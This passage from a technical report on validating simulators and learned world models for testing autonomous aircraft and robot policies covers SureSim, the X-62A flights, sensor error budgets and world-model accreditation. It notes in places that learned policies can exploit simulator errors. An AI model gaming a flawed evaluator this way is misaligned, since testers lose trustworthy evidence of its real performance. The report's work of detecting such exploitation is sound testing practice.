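Testers can also accept that some states will remain unvalidated and track how often the policy enters them. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a form of the lemma that requires the simulator to be accurate only in a known set of states, as long as the policy rarely leaves that set. Suppose the simulator's success rate is accurate to within 3 percentage points for missions that stay inside the validated set, and the policy leaves the set in 2 percent of missions. Even if the simulator is completely wrong about that 2 percent, its overall error is at most about 5 percentage points.

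The 2 percent has to be the frequency in real flights. Even if none of the 30 live flights leaves the validated set, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on that frequency is almost 10 percent, so the program would have to rely partly on the frequency in simulation.

A simple way to flag unvalidated states is to measure how far each visited state is from the nearest one in the live data, after putting height, speed and the other quantities on comparable scales. Singh's audit of a learned simulator, described earlier, gives some support for this, since the policies that failed had strayed much further from the recorded data than a policy that walked. But distance can mislead when a simulator's error starts abruptly. Live data at a height of 6 meters would make a state at 4 meters look well covered, although the glare bug begins between them, at 5.

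### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Checking the simulator state by state helps to find and correct its errors. For a fielding decision, the program also needs a single number with an honest margin of error. The control-variate method in the previous section provides one by correcting a large batch of simulated flights with a small number of matched live ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a close relative of it, called SureSim, on a robot arm. Its estimate is

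average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the matched trials

This equals the control-variate estimate with the weight c fixed at 1. SureSim adds a confidence interval that holds for any number of trials, provided that the score has a fixed range and the trials are a random sample. The usual interval for control variates has no such guarantee with small samples. When Badithela and colleagues used one simulator in place of reality and checked how often each interval contained the true average, the control-variate intervals seemed to become less reliable as the number of simulations grew.

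In the first real experiment, the arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate, using a policy trained only on a tomato. Each estimate used 60 matched objects and up to 700 additional simulated ones. At 90 percent confidence, the average interval was 16 percentage points wide, compared with 18.7 from the real trials alone. Adding simulation was estimated to reduce the real testing needed for the narrower interval by over 25 percent. Each of the 60 real scores was the average of five attempts, so the result rests on 300 attempts by the arm. Sixty single successes or failures would usually give a wider interval.

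The benefit depends on how well simulated and real scores agree from trial to trial. In the first experiment, their correlation was 0.72. For a second policy, a general-purpose robot model fine-tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59, and using more than 2,100 additional simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20 percent. When the researchers left out the hardest of this policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulator was no help.

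These results fit a simple calculation. SureSim can narrow the interval only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. When real and simulated scores have the same spread, this requires their correlation to be above 0.5.

More simulation can't make up for a poor match between simulated and real results. With the second policy, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulations, because the 60 matched trials limited how narrow it could get. Bias in the simulator does no harm, however, because the matched trials correct for it. The researchers tuned the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible in simulation, which would make a score based on simulation alone too optimistic.

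The guarantee also requires the matched trials and the additional simulations to represent the same mix of conditions. The robot experiments met this requirement only approximately, because the additional objects came from existing libraries of 3D models rather than from the collection of about 120 real objects. For the ship-following aircraft, each kind of weather and ship movement would have to occur as often in the simulations as in the missions that the live flights represent.

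This requirement conflicts with choosing live test points where the simulator looks doubtful. Badithela and colleagues leave such targeted sampling to future work. If testers can observe the doubtful conditions before takeoff, they can correct for oversampling them by weighting the results by how common each condition is in service. Suppose rough seas occur in 10 percent of missions, but the program flies half of its 30 test flights in them. The policy succeeds in 9 of the 15 flights in rough seas and 13 of the 15 elsewhere. The plain average is 73 percent, but the weighted estimate for service conditions is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 87 = 84 percent. The same correction doesn't work for altitude, because the policy chooses its altitude during the flight. A program that wants to probe low altitude by handing control to the policy there should leave those flights out of the estimate and use them only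 to check the simulator.

### The X-62A

The best-known test of learned combat policies on a full-size aircraft is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which also ran the AlphaDogfight Trials. Its teams trained agents in simulation and first flew them on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In those early flights, the agents used simulated weapons against simulated opponents, so they could experience real aerodynamics before facing a real aircraft. By September 2023, the X-62A was flying dogfights against a crewed F-16.

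Little is public about what the flights changed. DARPA did not list the differences it found between live and simulated results. The software changes reported by Edwards Air Force Base average about 4,800 lines per flight, but that figure doesn't show how many separate versions flew or what the changes were for.

Such frequent changes would make it very hard to estimate a success rate. If every flight carried a new version, then after one successful flight the teams could be 95 percent confident only that the version's true success rate was at least 5 percent. Each flight included many test points, so the teams had more evidence than that, but attempts within one flight are not fully independent because they share the same weather, aircraft and software.

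One-step comparisons would have been less affected. Data from the first flight can still test how the simulated F-16 responds to a command in any state that a later agent also visits, unless the teams changed the flight controls in between. They may have done so, since the X-62A can imitate the handling of other aircraft.

When DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, it did not say who had won or give simulated and live scores for the same agents. Outsiders would need those scores even to repeat Kadian and colleagues' correlation test. Security is an obvious reason to withhold results from air combat. The flights are good evidence that agents trained in simulation can control a fighter at close quarters with a safety pilot on board, but the published record contains very little information about how accurate the simulator was in the states the agents visited.

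## How realistic must simulated sensor data be for a perception model?

Simulated sensor data are realistic enough for a perception model when errors in the data change the model's performance by less than the intended use can tolerate. The detector on the ship-following aircraft should find the ship about as often in simulated frames as in real frames of the same scenes, and it should succeed and fail on mostly the same scenes. This is a separate requirement from whether the frames look right to a person.

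The answer also depends on which part of the aircraft is being tested. If testers feed ready-made detections to the flight policy, they may not need simulated images. Engineers from several companies who test self-driving software similarly said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning or control but unsuitable for perception. Lighting, shadows and sensor behavior can be expensive to reproduce faithfully.

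### Why the human eye is a poor judge

A detector can work without much of the detail that people notice. *VisionISP* (2019) describes an experiment that cut images from 8 bits per value to as few as 2, which leaves 4 brightness levels instead of 256. Detection performance hardly suffered, although the images would look crude to a person. However, the researchers had trained the detector on the reduced images, so one trained on normal images might perform poorly on them.

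A detector may also depend on noise, blur or texture that people ignore, especially when its target is small. *AVID* (2026) describes infrared and color images of distant aerial targets that are 8 to 16 pixels across, in frames of 320 by 256 pixels. A few pixels of blur can affect much of a target that size while the rest of the picture still looks fine.

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) tested how well a detector trained on plausible synthetic images finds drones in real ones. They used an image generator to make thermal-looking backgrounds, discarded those with obvious flaws, and placed 3D models of drones in front of them. The detector, RF-DETR-L, had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. After further training on 20,000 of the synthetic images, it found 79.6 percent of the drones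 in 3,000 real thermal images. It found 93.0 percent when trained instead on only 100 real images, and 95.0 percent when trained on the synthetic images and then the 100 real ones. Liiv and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so the 2-point gain from adding synthetic images could be chance, but the 13-point gap between training on synthetic images alone and on real images alone probably isn't.

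Modeling more of the physics doesn't guarantee that the data is realistic enough either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes simulators that calculate how surfaces heat up and radiate. Britain's former Defence Evaluation and Research Agency developed one of them, CAMEO-SIM, with the company Hunting Engineering to assess camouflage. Such a tool is a better starting point than an image generator, but training a ship detector is a different intended use from assessing camouflage.

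### Setting tolerances from an error budget

A team can work backward from the detector's task to the accuracy that the simulator needs:

1. Choose a task measure, and decide how much error in it the intended use allows. This is the error budget.
2. List the sensor parameters that could affect the measure, such as contrast, blur and noise.
3. Change one parameter at a time, run the detector on the altered frames, and record how much the measure changes. The change per unit is the detector's sensitivity to that parameter.
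4. Measure how far the simulator's value of each parameter is from the real camera's.
5. Multiply each error by its sensitivity, and add up the results.

With e for the simulator's errors, s for the sensitivities and B for the budget, the simulator passes if

|s₁ × e₁| + |s₂ × e₂| + |s₃ × e₃| + … ≤ B

Engineers already measure how sensor quality affects a detector's performance when they choose hardware. *LWIR sensor parameters for deep learning object detectors* (2021) varied the sensitivity and resolution of an infrared camera to find out how much a better camera would improve a detector. A program can use the same kind of measurement to decide how good a simulated camera has to be.

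Suppose the ship-following program chooses recall, the share of visible ships that the detector finds, as its measure and accepts a simulator error of up to 4 percentage points. The figures in this table are invented.

| Parameter | Simulator's error | Detector's sensitivity | Cost in recall | Cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 2% | 0.8 points per 1% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Blur | 0.03 pixel | 5 points per 0.1 pixel | 1.5 | 3.0 |
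| Noise | 5% | 0.1 point per 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.6 | 5.1 |

The total of 3.6 points is within the budget, so the simulator passes. The developer then retrains the detector, and its sensitivity to blur doubles to 10 points per 0.1 pixel. The total rises to 5.1 points and the simulator fails, although nobody has changed it. With contrast and noise using 2.1 points, the largest acceptable blur error falls from 0.038 to 0.019 pixel. (What retraining means for an existing accreditation is a separate question.)

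Changes of this size are realistic. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports tests of one infrared detector with several sets of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With one set, the detector scored 65.5 on clean images, 31.2 with added noise and 25.3 with defocus blur, so blur did more harm than noise. With another set, it scored 77.6, 28.1 and 52.5, so noise lowered the score by about 50 points and blur by only 25. The degradations in these tests were much stronger than the errors in the example, but the results show that a tolerance set for one version of a detector may not hold for another.

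Adding the errors directly is safer than taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is how engineers often combine independent random errors. The square-root method would give 2.2 points before retraining and 3.4 after, so the simulator would pass both times. But that method relies on errors partly canceling, and a simulator's errors are usually fixed. If its images are slightly too sharp, too clean and too high in contrast, all three errors raise recall together.

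The sensitivities are only estimates, too. Suppose the team blurs 1,000 frames by 0.1 pixel, and the detector loses the ship in 80 of them but finds it in 30 where it had missed it. Recall falls by 5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 7. At 7 points per 0.1 pixel, blur would lower recall by 2.1 points and the total loss would be 4.2, which is over the budget. With 4,000 frames and the same proportions, the upper limit would be 6 points and the total loss 3.9. The frames would have to show different scenes, since consecutive frames from one flight are nearly identical.

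A simulator that fails needs improvement only in some respects. After retraining, blur accounts for 3.0 of the 5.1 points, so the developer should work on blur first, perhaps by fitting the simulated camera to measurements of the real one. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes this kind of fitting for a commercial lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software adjusts the simulated lidar's parameters until its raw measurements match those of the real lidar, including the real lidar's characteristic distance errors.

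### Where the budget can mislead

The calculation assumes that each error acts separately and in proportion to its size. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt this. It tested three ship detectors on simulated images with varying resolution, blur and noise. The effects of blur and noise depended on the resolution, and in several experiments performance did not fall steadily as the images got worse. Small and moderate degradations caused no sudden breakdown, but all three detectors failed most consistently when severe blur and severe noise occurred together.

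A team can check for such interactions by testing the errors in combination. Three parameters, each either correct or wrong by the simulator's known error, give 8 combinations. Ten parameters would give 1,024, so a larger program would need to test a sample of them. In *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020), 390 samples from a radar simulator were enough to show that no single parameter was mainly responsible for the result. Each parameter's influence also depended on whether the researchers scored a run by its smallest, average or largest error.

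Non-linear responses can cause larger errors in the estimate. In the example, a blur of 0.1 pixel lowers recall by 5 points, so a linear calculation gives a loss of 1.5 points at 0.03 pixel. If recall instead drops by the full 5 points within the first 0.03 pixel and then levels off, the total loss is 7.1 points rather than 3.6. The team should therefore measure sensitivity at the size of the simulator's actual error as well as at larger ones, and repeat this across the operational envelope. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that the available methods can't validate a simulator in regions that have no live data and where the system's behavior may be highly non-linear.

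The budget also leaves out any effect that nobody has listed. Automatic gain control is an important one for infrared cameras. Many of them record 14-bit values, or about 16,000 levels, but give the detector an 8-bit image with 256. To make the values fit, the camera stretches each frame between its coldest and hottest points:

brightness = (signal − lowest signal in frame) / (highest − lowest signal in frame)

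*Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras* (2020) explains that automatic gain control can change an object's brightness from one frame to the next even when its temperature is constant. Suppose the signal from a ship's hull is 50 units above the sea's and the whole frame spans 200 units, so the hull stands out by 25 percent of the brightness range. When the ship turns and its hot funnel comes into view, the span rises to 1,000 units and the hull stands out by only 5 percent. In a simulator without gain control, the hull would still stand out by 25 percent.

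Liiv and colleagues found that added noise gave their synthetic images about the same overall texture as the real ones. The largest measured difference was in how jagged the distribution of brightness values was, with a median jaggedness score of 0.31 for the real test images and 0.10 for the synthetic ones. They attribute this difference to gain control, which their software didn't simulate.

Gain control is unlikely to explain the whole difference in recall, though. The real images in the training pool came from other cameras and scored only 0.13, close to the synthetic images, yet a detector trained on 100 of them performed much better. The drones themselves also differed greatly. Real ones have warm motors and cooler arms, whereas the synthetic ones were almost uniform shapes, with less than a quarter of the real drones' variation in edge strength.

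A detector's sensitivities are better measured on real frames than on simulated ones, where the simulator's own errors can distort the result. For example, a renderer that draws a crisp outline around every hull could make the detector look insensitive to noise, because the outline stays visible in noise that would hide a real hull. *AVID* offers a pattern to follow, applying seven kinds of degradation at five strengths to the infrared image, the color image or both. But a team can only add blur and noise to a real frame, since it can't cleanly remove what the camera has already put there. If the simulated camera is sharper than the real one, the team has to assume that the detector responds to reduced blur the way it responds to added blur.

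Finally, recall may be the wrong measure, because it doesn't reflect when the misses occur. Missing an extra 4% of a 20-minute flight adds up to 48 seconds. Single missed frames scattered through the flight would probably not affect the policy, but one 48-second gap may cause the aircraft to permanently lose track of the ship.

### Comparing real and simulated scenes

A more direct test is to record a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator, and run the detector on both versions. This test includes effects that nobody has listed, such as gain control, but it takes much more work because the team has to know where everything was in the real scene.

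*Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) compared detectors trained on real lidar data for self-driving cars with detectors trained on simulated data from identical scenarios. Those trained on simulated data had about 14 percent lower average precision, a combined measure of misses and false alarms. Because the scenarios were identical, a different mix of traffic can't explain the loss. Adding a simple noise model to the simulator reduced it.

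Paired scenes can also show which sensors a simulator reproduces badly. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares software simulation, a mixture of real and virtual elements, and the real world. The software simulation matched real camera input poorly, which contributed to wrong driving behavior. The mixed setup was closer to reality for both camera and lidar. The ship-following program could similarly fly the real aircraft and insert a simulated ship into its camera frames, which would keep the real sea and camera noise.

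Teams can compare simulated and real sensor data directly, or compare the outputs that downstream software produces from each. *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) recommends doing both and applies the combined method to three types of radar model: an idealized model, a model fitted to data and a ray-tracing model. It evaluates each for a specific use, testing software that tracks multiple objects. Differences in the raw data can help an engineer find a fault, while differences in the tracks show whether the fault matters for that use.

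Detector disagreement is a stricter measure than a difference in recall. Suppose a detector finds the ship in 850 of 1,000 real frames and in 850 of their simulated copies. Recall is the same for both sets. But if the detector finds 60 of the ships only in the real frames and another 60 only in the simulated ones, its results differ in 12 percent of the pairs. Two simulator errors, such as too little contrast and too little noise, may be canceling each other, and they might not cancel in other weather. The flight policy would also receive detections at different moments in simulation than in real flight. Counting disagreements does not require labeled frames, but a ship that the detector misses in both versions then counts as agreement.

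Any measure of disagreement between simulated and real data needs a baseline. Even two real cameras on the same aircraft would produce some disagreement, so the team should measure that first and judge the simulator against it.

When exact pairs aren't available, a team can compare two whole collections of images through a neural network's internal features, the lists of numbers into which the network converts each image. Liiv and colleagues used a distance of this type:

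distance = average similarity between real images + average similarity between synthetic images − 2 × average similarity between real and synthetic images

The distance between two collections of images is close to zero if their features have the same distribution. For close-up crops of the objects, the distance from the real test images, multiplied by 1,000, was 160 for the synthetic images and 85 for real thermal images from other datasets, so even the real images were far from zero.

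The distance did not reliably predict performance. When Liiv and colleagues added almost 20,000 ordinary color photographs of birds to the synthetic training set, the distance rose from 160 to 302, yet all nine detectors improved on the study's main measure, which gives more credit for more accurate boxes. Part of the increase in distance must reflect the difference between birds and drones, and learning to tell them apart can be useful. But recall fell for five of the nine detectors, including all four versions of RF-DETR, so a program with a recall requirement might have concluded that the birds made the training set worse.

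Their distance also used the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, which may respond to different things than the detectors do. Using the detector's own features would bring the measure closer to the task, but the measure would then change every time the detector was retrained. Feature distances are probably most useful for quickly finding strange batches of synthetic images, but they can't show that a simulator is within 4 points of recall.

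### Neural rendering

Neural rendering produces images with a learned model instead of hand-built 3D objects and lighting formulas. Some systems reconstruct a scene from real recordings, and others redraw a conventional simulator's output to look more like real footage.

*NeuralSRender* (2026) describes a system that redraws video from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. When tested on real photographs, detectors trained on the original video had an average precision of 16.7 out of 100, and those trained on the redrawn video reached 19.4. For labeling every pixel as road, car, building and so on, redrawing raised the score from 32.4 to 40.8. When the system was guided only by the distance to each surface, the labeling score still rose, to 37.4, but detection fell to 14.7. No single realism score could capture this result, because the same images were better than the original video for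 training one task and worse for the other.

*SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from the self-driving company Waabi, reconstructs driving scenes from recorded camera and lidar data and compares its method with an earlier one, UniSim. SaLF's images were clearly worse on LPIPS, a learned measure intended to match human judgments of similarity (0.34 to 0.37 against 0.29, where lower is better). But when the researchers ran driving software on 187 real highway recordings and their simulated copies, the real and simulated detections agreed better with SaLF (0.78 against 0.74), and the endpoints of the car's planned paths were 16 percent closer. The image scores came from a different dataset, so this isn't a clean test of human-like similarity against usefulness, but it suggests that a military program could choose the wrong renderer if it judged by how the images look.

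SaLF is also faster than UniSim, producing about 55 camera frames per second compared with 1.3, and it needed less than 30 minutes to learn a scene. That speed could make reconstructed scenes practical for training as well as testing.

Both of these studies fed fixed recordings or images to the software. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a way to isolate the sensor's share of the error when the software's decisions also affect what the sensor records next. The researchers replayed 50 driving clips twice, first giving the driving software the real car's perception results and then making it interpret rendered images. The simulated traffic and vehicle dynamics were the same both times, so any additional drift from the real car's path in the second run came from the rendering and the perception software's response to it.

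Poor rendering can also make good software fail a test. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a camera-based driving model consistently failed an urban scenario in the plain CARLA simulator, then completed every run with a visual reconstruction of the real street. *Cam2Sim* tested only one scenario, but a program that relied on the plain simulator would have rejected the model for failures caused by the graphics.

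A neural renderer needs verification as software, and it also becomes less reliable away from the viewpoints in its recordings. Chen and colleagues trained on every second frame and measured image quality on the frames in between, which is an easy test because each of those viewpoints lies between two known ones. They also compared several methods with the camera moved by 2 meters, and a competing system with an additional image-correcting network performed better than their own method, SaLF. An aircraft flying at 25 meters per second with its heading 10 degrees off would drift 2 meters from the recorded path in about half a second. A learned flight policy is therefore likely to leave the well-rendered region soon, and a team should measure the detector's errors at the distances from the recorded path that the policy reaches.

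### Sensor inputs, timing and randomness

In the AI guidebook, the Department of Defense lists several reasons why simulators for machine learning are hard to validate. Three of them concern the data that reach the model, and a test team could turn them into questions:

- Sensor inputs: Do the simulated inputs contain every feature of the real environment that affects the model? If the team tests the detector alone, does it get the same kind of input as it would inside the complete aircraft?
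- Timing: Do inputs reach the model, and do its outputs leave it, at the same moments as in the real system?
- Randomness: Does the simulator reproduce the random variation in the sensors, the actuators, the computing time and the learned software itself?

The guidebook also asks whether synthetic data are "operationally equivalent" to real data. An error budget makes this measurable. For example, the ship-following program could call simulated frames equivalent if they change recall by no more than 4 points. But that covers only the sensor inputs, and testers can get the other two badly wrong without changing recall.

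Suppose the aircraft turns at 20 degrees per second and its camera has 20 pixels per degree. If real frames reach the policy 50 milliseconds later than simulated ones, the ship's reported position is off by another degree, or 20 pixels. Even if every frame were perfect and the detector found every ship, the policy would steer by older information than any it was trained on. Testers can find this error by recording when each frame, detection and command occurs in the real aircraft and comparing those times with the simulator's.

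Simulated noise can also be unrealistic. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, many simulators draw noise from a bell curve with a fixed spread, although real noise varies with heat and interference. A simulator also needs to reproduce how noise behaves over time. Part of an infrared camera's noise is a fixed pattern that stays on the same pixels from frame to frame. If the aircraft's tracking software averages nine frames, it reduces the noise that is new in each frame to a third but leaves the fixed pattern. The flight policy makes this worse by holding the ship near the center of the picture, where errors in the same pixels keep affecting its image. A simulator that draws new noise for every frame could therefore match the real camera's noise level and still make a faint ship too easy to track.

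## How can machine-learned parts of a simulator be verified and validated?

A learned component, such as a neural renderer, is a part of a simulator that developers fit to data instead of programming by hand. Nobody specifies how it should respond to every input, so verification has to examine the training data and test the component on new inputs. Validation still means comparing the component's output with the real world, but it needs data that was not used in training.

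The available checks depend on what the component replaces:

| Learned component | What verification can check | Referent | How an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast approximation of a physics code | Agreement with the code on new inputs | The code itself, then wind-tunnel and flight data | Small errors in force build up into wrong speeds and positions |
| Sensor renderer | Known effects, such as a hull looking larger at shorter range | Real frames from the same viewpoint | A missed detection leads to a turn, and the new viewpoint is further from the recorded ones |
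| Opponent or teammate | Limits on speed, turning and sensors | Exercises, intelligence reports, expert judgment | One unrealistic move changes every later move on both sides |
| World model | Whether different commands have correspondingly different results | Live missions with the same policy and starting conditions | Each generated frame becomes an input for the next |

Whether a small error grows depends on the policy as well as the component. Let eₜ be the gap between the simulated and real positions of the ship-following aircraft after t steps, and let ε be the new error that the component adds at each step. In the simplest case,

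eₜ₊₁ = k × eₜ + ε

where k is the factor by which the loop of policy and simulator shrinks or enlarges an existing gap. Suppose ε is 1 centimeter and each step lasts one second. If k is 0.9, because the policy keeps steering back toward the ship, the gap settles at 10 centimeters. If k is 1, it reaches 12 meters after 20 minutes. If k is 1.01, it passes 150 kilometers, so the simulated flight no longer has anything to do with the real one. Real errors are less regular, but the same component can clearly be accurate enough for one policy and useless for the next. The simulation lemma, derived earlier, converts such one-step errors into points of score.

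### Verification without a specification

In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense interprets Instruction 5000.61 as requiring verification, validation and accreditation of machine-learning models and of the data used to develop and assess them. This is a broad reading for something like the ship detector, because the instruction defines a model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. A learned component of a simulator does represent such a thing, so the instruction covers it even on a narrower reading.

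The guidebook redefines verification and validation for learned models. Verifying the data means checking that there are enough examples and that they are correct, properly labeled and not deliberately corrupted. Validating the data means checking that the examples cover the intended mission. Verifying the model means showing that it performs its task reasonably well on data not used in training. Validating the model means showing that this performance is adequate for the intended environment.

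Verification of this kind is weaker than comparing code with a formula. A test score is an average over the test examples, but training can lead a policy to the few inputs where the component is wrong. The guidebook also said in February 2025 that no procedures or standards for accrediting machine-learning models had appeared, so a program had to work out its own.

One method that the guidebook describes, metamorphic testing, partly makes up for the missing specification. Testers may not know the correct output for an input, but they often know how the output should change when they alter the input. For a world model of the ship-following mission, they could try three changes:

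- Mirror the first frame and all steering commands. The generated flight should also be mirrored, apart from details such as the direction of the sun.
- Increase the throttle during an approach. The ship should grow faster in the frame.
- Change the number painted on the hull. The ship's motion should stay the same.

A component that fails one of these tests has a fault, but passing doesn't rule out errors that preserve the tested relationship, such as a drag force that is 20 percent too low at every speed.

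Verification also has to cover the settings used to run the component. Many video-generating world models produce each frame by refining random noise in several steps, and developers can save time by using fewer steps. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents (2026)* compared three robot policies inside five world models. With only two steps, some of the world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real-world order. Two world models with a different internal representation kept the correct order. An accreditation that named the trained model but not the number of steps could therefore cover two simulators that rank the same policies differently.

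### Fast approximations

An approximation of a physics code is the easiest learned component to verify because the code can supply the correct answer for any input. Suppose an accurate aerodynamics code takes a minute to calculate the forces on an aircraft. That is too slow for a million training episodes, so the developer runs the code 5,000 times and fits a fast model, called a metamodel or emulator, to the results.

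The Department of Defense's simulation guidebook recommends different techniques for different outputs. For a code that always gives the same continuous answer for the same input, it recommends Gaussian process interpolation, which estimates unknown outputs from nearby known ones. A common choice assumes that two outputs whose inputs are a distance r apart have a correlation of

exp(−r²/λ)

where λ controls how quickly the similarity fades. If the input is airspeed and λ is 100, outputs 5 meters per second apart have a correlation of 0.78, and outputs 20 meters per second apart have one of only 0.02. The method therefore also reports more uncertainty far from the known outputs, though this estimate is only as good as the choice of λ.

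The guidebook divides the code's results into a training set to build the approximation, a screening set to add to it where necessary, and an evaluation set to test it on unseen cases. Similar performance on all three suggests that the approximation has neither memorized its examples nor missed the main pattern.

If the simulator will be used with a learned policy, the evaluation set should also include inputs that the policy produces. The developer could record speeds and angles from simulated flights, run a few thousand of them through the slow code, and examine the largest disagreements with the learned model. The developer would need to repeat this check as training proceeds, because a policy can learn to exploit errors between the original test points.

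Comparing the approximation with the code doesn't measure the code's own errors. If the approximation is within 2 percent of the code and the code is within 3 percent of the real forces, the total error could be about 5 percent. The guidebook's 0-to-9 Model Validation Levels reflect this limit by capping a model's score at the level of its most authoritative referent. Predictions from physics have a level of 2, compared with 8 for live tests of the system. An approximation compared only with the physics code could therefore score at most 2, even if it matched the code perfectly.

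Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 allows metamodels to be used to understand a simulator's results across the operational envelope and to help quantify uncertainty. It doesn't explicitly allow them to replace the simulator in runs for record. Since the manual covers any representation that delivers results for such runs, a metamodel used this way would probably need its own accreditation.

### The July 2026 proposal for world models

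A single world model that generates video can replace a simulator's physics, sensors and other actors. It takes the latest frames and the policy's action and generates the next frames, to which the policy responds.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for deciding when results from a learned world model can count as safety evidence. Testing normally uses a trusted simulator to evaluate an untrusted policy. A world model is itself an unverified product of training, so the paper argues that it needs accreditation before it is used to evaluate a policy.

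They also argue that realistic video is poor evidence that a world model responds correctly to actions. The usual realism score, Fréchet Video Distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos without matching each video to the action that led to it. Suppose a world model ignored every steering command and always generated smooth footage of a ship near the center of the frame. It could get an excellent realism score, and a policy that flew in the wrong direction would appear to succeed.

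A world model trained on recordings of human pilots learns what happens after the actions that pilots usually take. A learned policy may choose other actions, such as a hard turn 3 meters above the waves, and the world model will still generate a plausible-looking result. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

Their standard has five levels, and a model must meet the requirements of each level before it can claim the next:

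| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks plausible, which supports no claim about a policy | Scores for visual realism and stability over time |
| L1: action-robust | The generated world responds to the policy's actions | Different commands produce correspondingly different results |
| L2: envelope-declared | Results are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of run | Reactions that match real behavior, a limit on accumulated error, and a way to detect and reject unfamiliar inputs |
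| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell whether the simulator or the policy caused a failure at or beyond the boundary | Recognizable signs of simulator failure, and a method of attribution based on real failures |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, success in simulation predicts success in reality | A measured correlation between simulated and real results |

The second level, L1, shows only that actions make a difference, and comparison with real behavior starts at L2. Engineers choose a conventional simulator's operational envelope, but a world model's envelope depends on its training data, so its boundary is statistical. Training several world models and looking for disagreement between them is one way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Results outside the envelope remain inadmissible even at L4.

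Oefinger and colleagues tested the lower levels on two driving world models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), using 400 clips. A separate learned model estimated what the car had done in each generated video. Vista scored better on two measures of visual realism, but Epona followed the commanded maneuver 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for Vista and 12.5 percent for guessing. Epona's average distance from the commanded path stayed within 1.8 meters, half the width of a US lane, for runs of up to 3.2 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for Vista.

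This supports separating realism from response to actions, but it doesn't test the full standard. The models were compared with the commanded path rather than a real car's motion, so neither reached L2. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. There are also no general methods yet for setting the envelope or reliably rejecting unfamiliar inputs.

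They also say that a generative world model's reality gap can't be measured because no recording exists of the futures it invents, which overstates the problem. Testers can't check a single invented flight, but they can run the same policy many times in the model and in reality and compare the success rates, much as L4 requires. L4's correlation requirement is too weak for many accreditations, because simulated and real success rates can correlate highly and still differ by a large constant amount. A program that needs the success rate itself should also limit the size of the error.

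### How well world models have predicted results

Most experiments have used robot arms, and some results are very good. *WorldEval (2025)* reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance, based on over 1,000 real trials. *PlayWorld (2026)* found a correlation of 0.88 across 18 policies, each tested in 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations (2026)* reported a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each run in the same 90 sessions.

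With so few policies, these figures are less precise than they look. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.85 to 1.00 for the six policies and 0.69 to 0.95 for the 18. The test with six policies also seems to have been easier, because the world model received each session's first observation and sequence of actions, then generated the rest, so an error in a generated frame couldn't change the next action.

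The correlation between a learned simulator and a conventional one also depends on which policies are tested. *RoboScape (2025)* reported a correlation of 0.953 using versions of one policy saved at different stages of training. An early version that barely works is easy to distinguish from a finished one, but accreditation is more likely to involve several competent policies that fail for different reasons.

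A harder comparison gave much worse results. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five policies on each of 20 two-armed tasks in seven world models and compared their success rates with those in a conventional simulator. The best world model had an average correlation of 0.597 with this reference simulator, and two of the seven had negative correlations. Chance explains little of the disagreement, since a second run of the reference simulator had a correlation of 0.942 with the first.

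The world models were even less reliable at showing where policies failed. When one policy had to arrange blocks by size, 66 percent of its reference runs failed while the robot was grasping the small block. In one world model, 6 percent of runs failed at that step and 46 percent failed later, when the robot put a block down. A developer who relied on that world model would have worked on how the robot puts blocks down instead of how it grasps the small one.

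Zhang and colleagues also selected 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The world models underestimated the difference in 95 percent of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to 0. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Because the study selected pairs with large differences, the 95 percent figure doesn't apply to scene changes in general. But sharp changes between similar scenes matter most to a tester looking for the edge of the operational envelope.

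World models also tend to be too optimistic. In *Persistent Robot World Models (2026)*, both models tested made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though with only five real runs for each policy and task. *DreamTrue (2026)* describes a baseline world model that often showed a robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The fitted relationship between its predictions and a reference simulator was

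predicted success = 0.919 × reference success + 8.7 points

so a policy that succeeded 10 percent of the time would appear to succeed 18 percent of the time, while one at 90 percent would appear at 91. The error was largest for the policies that a test most needs to reject. With additional training on the results of altered actions, the average error fell from 12.9 to 7.1 points and the overall bias almost disappeared.

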